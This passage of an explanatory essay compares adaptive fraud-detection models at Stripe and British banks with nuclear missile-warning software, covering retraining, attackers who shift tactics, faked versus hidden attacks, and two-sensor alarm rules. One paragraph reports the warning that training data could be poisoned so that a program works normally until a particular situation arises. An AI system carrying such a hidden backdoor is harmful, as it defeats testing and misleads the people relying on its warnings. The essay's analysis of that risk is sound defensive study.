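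Coinbase doesn't disclose how many frauds the fixed model caught, so readers can't tell whether the better systems caught most of the burst or less than half. A replay also can't show what the thieves would have done next. They were responding to the defenses Coinbase had at the time, and would presumably have changed their approach if the new system had blocked them.

### Retraining every night

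Fraud teams can update their models quickly. The payment company Stripe moved to training new models daily, according to Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*. Stripe's *How we built it* reports that a later redesign cut training time to less than two hours. Stripe's engineers also study past attacks in detail and meet every week to discuss what researchers have found on criminal forums. Other companies wait for performance to drop before retraining. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes an online shopping platform that retrains when the seven-day average of its main performance measure falls by 5 percent. In one 90-day period, for example, this happened on day 32, and recovery took about a week.

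Nobody seems to know the best schedule for retraining. *When to Retrain* (2026) points out that most companies retrain at fixed intervals, partly because there is little evidence about when more sophisticated schedules work better. The old model stays in service until its replacement is ready. In the meantime, fraud teams often add a handwritten rule against the new attack, which they drop once the new model can detect it.

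In card testing, criminals run many small charges to find out which stolen cards still work. Stripe says a new model raised the share of these attacks it catches on its largest customers from 59 to 97 percent. WhiteSight, a financial technology newsletter, says such attacks have fallen by 80 percent on Stripe while rising across the industry. The numbers are Stripe's own. If they are right, at least some of the criminals probably moved from Stripe to easier targets.

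British fraud figures suggest a similar shift. In 2025, banks stopped 70 pence of every pound that criminals tried to steal, according to the annual survey of the trade body UK Finance (Payment Expert, 2026), up from 67 pence the year before (TechRound). Losses from payments that customers never authorized, mostly card fraud, fell by 5 percent, while losses from scams that trick customers into sending the money themselves rose by 19 percent. Experts quoted in *UK fraud losses rise as AI scams drive new warnings* (Bacudo, 2026) say criminals are changing tactics as banks strengthen their payment defenses. A good detector can therefore change what opponents do without stopping them. A state that gave up on getting missiles past the sensors might look for another way to deliver a weapon, and a missile filter's statistics would not reveal that change.

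### Fraud with AI

Criminals also use AI, to clone voices and to generate fake profiles and identity documents. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports that the FBI received 22,364 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. That is about 4 percent of the $20.9 billion in losses from all the online crime reported to the bureau (SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026)).

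The true figure is probably higher. The FBI warned that its count may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and a victim fooled by a cloned voice may never find out that it was cloned. This was the first such count, so it can't show a trend, and it doesn't show how much of the money criminals would have stolen anyway with older methods. UK Finance thinks AI has made it easier to become a scammer, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*, and that seems the safest conclusion. The lesson for missile warning is limited, because a government with nuclear missiles already has skilled people to plan a deception. A small group that wanted to fake an attack has more to gain from easy access to expertise.

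### Eleven thousand cases a day

Britain had 4.06 million confirmed fraud cases in 2025 and lost about £1.28 billion to them. That is about 11,000 cases a day, with an average loss of £315 per case.

| | Payment fraud | Nuclear missile attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | About 11,000 confirmed cases a day in Britain | None so far |
| Harm from one miss | About £315 | The loss of whatever the warning would have made possible |
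| When the truth is known | Often weeks later | Within about half an hour |
| New training data | Every day | Only other launches and simulations |
| Harm from one false alarm | An annoyed customer | From a conference call to a nuclear war |

A bank can learn to detect a new type of fraud from the cases it misses. If it misses the first 200, it has lost perhaps £63,000 and gained 200 positive examples. It can also tolerate many false alarms. Stripe wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of legitimate payments, and about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, so even if it caught every fraud, only about half of the payments it blocked would be fraudulent.

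None of this carries over to attack assessment, because randomizing, retraining overnight and writing a rule after the first wave all require the defender to survive that wave. The defender would quickly learn whether an attack was real, but the warheads would also arrive quickly. A nuclear attacker picks the moment and may act only once, so the defender may have no later chance to use what it learned.

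Launch detection falls between the two. In a regional war, missiles may arrive day after day, and opponents change their missiles, decoys and timing. Engineers can then retrain on last week's launches, much as a bank does on last week's frauds. But an opponent who is saving something for a larger war won't show it in a smaller one. The Space Force's positive examples come partly from rivals' own missile tests, so the rivals have some control over what its software learns. Paul Scharre, in his debate at CSIS, raised the worse possibility that an opponent could corrupt the training data so that a program works normally until a particular situation arises. Ordinary testing could easily miss such a flaw, because testers would look for failures in situations they had thought of.

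### Hiding an attack and faking one

Fraud theory also leaves out opponents who want to cause a false alarm, though somebody might want a government to believe in a nuclear attack that isn't happening. In Dalvi and colleagues' game, the adversary can't alter honest messages and gains nothing when the filter blocks one. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (2019) makes the related point that spammers want a result that benefits them and don't want to harm a classifier for its own sake. These assumptions fit thieves well, since they rarely gain anything when a bank refuses an honest customer.

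Falcone and colleagues expect different opponents to pursue these two aims. A major nuclear power would be more likely to hide real missiles, to leave Washington less time to decide, while a terrorist group or a smaller state would be more likely to fake an attack, perhaps to start a war between two other countries. The division is plausible, but a major power could also want false alarms, because they can help cause a later miss. In *Bolt Out of the Blue*, published in War on the Rocks, Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley of the National Defense University warn that operators who have been misled by false alarms that an enemy secretly caused will hesitate to report a real attack.

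The two aims require opposite defenses. Suppose an opponent has a 10 percent chance of deceiving each of two sensors, independently.

| Rule for raising an alarm | A fake attack succeeds | A real attack stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor is enough | 19% | 1% |
| Both sensors must agree | 1% | 19% |

Under the second rule, which requires both sensors to agree, an opponent must deceive both to fake an attack but only one to hide a real attack. Worst-case reasoning can't show which rule is better, because the worst case depends on whether the opponent wants to fake an attack or hide one. Nuño and Standley think the people who build American sensors for nuclear explosions require agreement too often. They write that insiders call the result "the silent sensor syndrome."

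A government can set different rules for different decisions. One sensor can be enough to wake people up and start a conference, while any irreversible action requires both. NORAD's series of conferences worked roughly this way in calm times. The percentages in the table assume separate sensors, but an opponent who got into software that handles both could falsify both readings at once.

Waiting to retaliate helps against both an opponent who fakes an attack and one who hides a real one. A deception can make missiles appear on a screen, but it can't produce the flash and radiation of a nuclear explosion, which other American satellite sensors are designed to detect. Falcone and colleagues argue that Winnefeld's delayed response would therefore frustrate someone faking an attack. It would also make hiding an attack less attractive, because confusing the president for half an hour would no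 longer prevent retaliation.

### An attacker who can't rehearse

The lack of repetition also hurts a nuclear attacker, who can't learn from a series of low-stakes failures. By contrast, if a detector stops 97 percent of thefts, a thief who makes 100 independent attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once and learning what works.

Hardt and colleagues warn against relying on a secret classifier, since outsiders can often work out its rules from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models people who estimate the classifier from examples of its earlier decisions. In attack assessment, opponents have no decisions about real attacks to study. They can watch how a rival reacts to missile tests and exercises, but that mostly shows how the system treats harmless launches. Secrecy therefore gives more protection here than in banking, as long as it lasts. Someone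 who stole a copy of the program could rehearse against it as often as they liked, and the owner might never know.

Not knowing may be enough to deter. The 2018 *Nuclear Posture Review* said that potential adversaries can have "no confidence" in a surprise first strike. A rough calculation shows why doubt could matter so much. Let *G* be what the attacker gains if the strike succeeds, *L* what it loses if the strike fails and the victim retaliates, and *p* the chance of success. Compared with staying at peace, attacking pays only if

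*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

If retaliation would be 999 times as bad for the attacker as success would be good, the attacker needs to be more than 99.9 percent sure of success. No simulation of another country's secret warning system could justify that much confidence. For the United States, though, the submarines that would survive a surprise attack probably deter attackers more than doubts about any warning program do.

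In a crisis, the attacker may no longer expect peace if it holds back. Suppose it thinks the other side is about to strike first, and puts the expected loss from waiting at 900 on the same scale. Attacking then only has to be better than that loss, instead of better than zero, so the required chance of success falls from 99.9 percent to 9.9 percent. An attacker that desperate might try a deception it has never been able to test. The defender would also be growing less sure of its warnings. Falcone and colleagues expect tampering with warning systems to make leaders trust their own sensors less, and to increase the risk that one side strikes first.
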